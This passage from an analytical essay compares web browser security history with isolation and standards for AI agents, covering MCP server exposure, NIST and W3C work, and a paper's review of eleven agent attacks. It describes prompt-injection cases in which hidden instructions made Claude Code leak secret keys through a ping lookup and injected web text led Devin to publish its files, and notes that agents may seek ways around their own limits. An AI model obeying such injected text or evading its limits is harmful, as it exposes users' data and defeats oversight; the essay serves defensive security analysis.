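A vendor's control over its product makes mistakes easier to correct, if the vendor wants to correct them. Anthropic took auto mode from a preview to the default in less than five months, whereas Google needed almost three years to turn off `document.domain` after West suggested it. Anthropic also fixed the flaw in Cowork's allowlist without waiting for anyone else. But a company can loosen a default just as quickly.

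*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, points out another advantage of explicit limits. If a vendor removes a domain from an enforced allowlist and changes nothing else, everything the list blocked before stays blocked. Training a model to resist one kind of attack does not guarantee that it will still resist the other kinds it resisted before.

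But agents are already acquiring old software of their own. Many rely on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Wei and Xiong report roughly 50 public MCP servers when the protocol launched in November 2024 and more than 10,000 by December 2025. They also cite a study that found 7,973 live servers reachable over the internet in May 2026, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without authentication. The same study tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard way to give an app limited access to an account, and found an authentication flaw in every one.

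Some of the open servers are probably harmless, just as an asterisk in a Flash policy file was harmless for a weather service. But if a vendor required authentication, about two in five of these servers would stop working with its agent until their operators made changes. Google faced a similar problem when it changed Chrome's default for cookies. Vendors will probably have less freedom to tighten rules as businesses build more on these servers.

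### Text without a reliable origin and tasks without a policy

When a web page loads a script, the browser knows the script's address, and the site's owner has chosen to include it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents have no equivalent of either. An agent cannot reliably tell where an instruction in its context window came from, and no developer has decided in advance what the user's task requires.

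They illustrate the lack of a policy with a user who asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's GitLab account. Nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request. A phone app is different, because its developer knows what it does and can list the permissions it needs.

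Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent's permissions should change, but its context window now contains text from strangers, which could influence a model choosing the new permissions. Clearing the context window first would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

Agents sometimes need to follow instructions they find, so forbidding them to do so would not solve the problem. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. While summarizing an issue, it might also read that the issue depends on another one and usefully summarize both. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web page that loads new code while it runs. Browsers limit such code with the same-origin policy, restricted frames and Content Security Policy, whereas agents mostly rely on training the model to prioritize some instructions over others.

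The argument about origins is slightly too pessimistic, because the software around the model can usually identify which page a piece of text came from when it arrives and label it, as SOPGuard does. Labeling new text that the model writes is harder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats carrying labels through a model as an unsolved problem, and SOPGuard has to rely on the model to report which texts it used.

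The argument about policies also needs some qualification, because Content Security Policies had authors and most were still easy to bypass. Having an author helps only if that author knows how to write a good policy and has an incentive to do so. ceLLMate, which Fernandes helped design, would have websites write the policies and a model choose among them for each task.

Agents may also look for ways around their own limits while pursuing a task, so an isolation rule has to withstand the agent as well as outside attackers.

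### What eleven past attacks had in common

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven demonstrated attacks on agents and asks which established security principles failed in each. Its table gives these totals:

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks in which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Private data must not reach places that should not have it | 11 |
| Least privilege | A program gets only the access its task needs | 6 |
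| Complete mediation | An enforced check covers every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted parts of the system | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to misjudge prompts and settings | 2 |

One of the attacks used a small exception in Claude Code's approval rules. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and include them in an address to ping. To look up that address, the user's computer sent it, including the keys, to a server the attacker controlled.

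Another attack used a testing tool that let the coding agent Devin make programs on its machine reachable from the internet. Text injected into a website got Devin to start a server containing all its files and use the tool to make the server public.

The paper concludes that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits in the software around it. It predicts that three mechanisms will prevent a large fraction of attacks: separating instructions from data, generating a verified policy for each task, and tracking where information goes. It also describes unsolved research problems for all three, so the prediction is about future systems.

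The table supports the first part of the conclusion fairly well. These attacks succeeded against real products whose makers had presumably trained the models to behave safely. An enforced limit would have stopped some of the attacks whatever the model did. For instance, blocking unapproved network lookups would have kept Claude Code from sending out the keys.

The total of 11 out of 11 is less informative. Rehberger demonstrated ten of the eleven attacks and coauthored the paper by Christodorescu and colleagues that analyzes them. Most of the attacks steal data, which is almost by definition a failure of information flow. A sample of incidents in which agents deleted the wrong files would produce different totals. The paper also classifies an attack on ChatGPT's memory inconsistently, as a violation of least privilege in the text but not in the table.

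Tracking information would also require exceptions. Security engineers call a permitted release of private data "declassification", such as sending an order number from an email to a shop. "Endorsement" means trusting material from an untrusted source for a particular purpose, such as following a tool's documentation. The paper acknowledges that deciding who may authorize these exceptions is an old and difficult problem. A company that adopted information tracking would therefore face the same pressure browser makers did, although it could make each exception much narrower than access to a whole domain.

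### Standards work in late 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had several projects on agents by late 2026, but none had produced a finished technical standard for isolating them. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. According to Executive Gov, a news site about government contracting, the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

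In October, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document recommends giving agents only the access their tasks need, limiting their network access to a strict allowlist where possible, and routing any traffic through a monitored gateway. The better sandboxes for coding agents work in much the same way. But the document is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and it doesn't count prompt injection as a primary cause of the incidents it covers.

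More detailed guidance is taking longer. NIST maintains a large catalog of security controls, and it plans "overlays" that adapt the catalog to particular kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* dates the concept paper to August 2025. By October 20, 2026, NIST had posted only an outline for predictive AI, which is a separate category from agents. (The title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order requires US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence".)

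NIST is also working on vocabulary and on how to identify agents. On November 9 it released a draft classification of attacks on agents and possible defenses, with comments due by December 18. NIST intends the classification to inform later standards (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series of NIST posts on identity, authentication and authorization. Reliable identities would help a website recognize an agent and decide what to allow, which few websites can do today.

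The W3C has held workshops on AI agents and the web. According to Wei and Xiong, in May 2026 Google introduced WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a site offer an agent a defined set of tools. Developers could test it in Chrome 149 through an origin trial. Offering these tools does not forbid the other actions an agent could perform by clicking.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the standards for origins and cookies, also publishes the OAuth standard. MCP's 2026 specification uses OAuth to control access to tool servers. OAuth can limit which accounts and services an agent reaches, but it does not separate content from different sources once the agent has read it.

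Companies have also moved MCP and A2A, a protocol that lets agents pass tasks to one another, to a shared foundation. A2A lets an agent present a signed description of itself. Wei and Xiong point out that this establishes who the agent claims to be but doesn't limit the authority another agent passes to it. They argue that the industry is standardizing its "plumbing" before agreeing on what authority means. They are promoting their own model of authority, but the published work largely supports their view.

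Work on standards for agents is starting early compared with the web. Barth's written definition of an origin appeared about fifteen years after Navigator 2.0, by which time changing the rule would have broken much of the web. NIST and the W3C have begun work on agents while the main products are only a year or two old. However, these products are spreading much faster than browsers did in the 1990s, which leaves less time to agree on a rule before people rely on agents that work without one.

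### The web's restraints and their counterparts

Browser makers and standards bodies slowed erosion in several ways, some more successful than others. Agents have at least a partial counterpart to each:

| Restraint on the web | Counterpart for agents | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| The party at risk opts in, as with CORS | Partial. Codex users must turn on internet access in the cloud, but websites usually have no say in what a visitor's agent reads | OpenAI and its users. Websites would take part under ceLLMate, a research design |
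| No new power without a check, as with preflight requests | Partial. Chrome checks some new origins and auto mode checks most commands, but models make many of the decisions | Google and Anthropic |
| Powerful features only in return for isolation, as with COOP and COEP | Weak. Claude Code can skip prompts for sandboxed commands, but auto mode does not require the sandbox | Anthropic and its users |
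| Measured removal, as with `document.domain` | Partial. Vendors collect usage data and can phase in changes, but publish few figures | Each vendor |
| Shared standards and tests | Early. There are drafts, voluntary advice and research benchmarks such as SOPBench | NIST, the W3C, protocol groups and independent researchers |

On the web, several parties share this work. The airline in the CORS example decides whom to admit, the browser enforces the decision, and a standards group maintains the rule. An agent's vendor often sets the default, supplies the check and measures how well it works, so outsiders have less opportunity to object before a change takes effect. The vendor also earns money when people use the agent more. Its decisions can still be sound. The reviewers who slowed the removal of `document.domain` to protect existing sites worked on Chrome itself, and Anthropic has published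 details of its own failures.

Opt-in would be the most valuable restraint to copy, because it protected sites that did nothing, but it is hard to apply to a browser agent, which uses the account holder's own login. A website with a veto over agents might also use it to protect its advertising income or to keep customers from comparing prices, and users have a legitimate claim to read their own email with whatever software they choose. Asking both the user and the site to approve sensitive actions, as ceLLMate does, seems better than letting either decide everything.

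Vendors could require isolation for powerful features much sooner. For example, Anthropic could offer auto mode only in a sandbox. That would protect users when the classifier makes a mistake, but it would also block some tools and push some users back to bypassing prompts. Unlike the browser makers, who had already switched off `SharedArrayBuffer`, Anthropic would be restricting a feature that people use every day. A vendor could still require isolation from launch for a new feature, such as access to a company's private network.

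Shared tests would make it easier to notice when a rule gets weaker. Schwenk and colleagues compared browsers with one set of tests, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner made a similar comparison of browser agents. But no standard specified whether an agent should read a frame from another origin, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner had no rule agreed on by all the vendors to test the products against. A small public set of tests, repeated after each major release, would show whether an agent had gained access to frames, files or domains it could not reach before.

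Vendors could also publish how often people use each exception. Google's counts for `document.domain` were imperfect, but reviewers could question them and ask for a slower rollout. Anthropic had already decided to make auto mode the default when it published its approval figures in the announcement of that change. If vendors regularly published how many sessions run without a sandbox, with every domain allowed or with prompts bypassed, outsiders could follow the trend before the next default changes.
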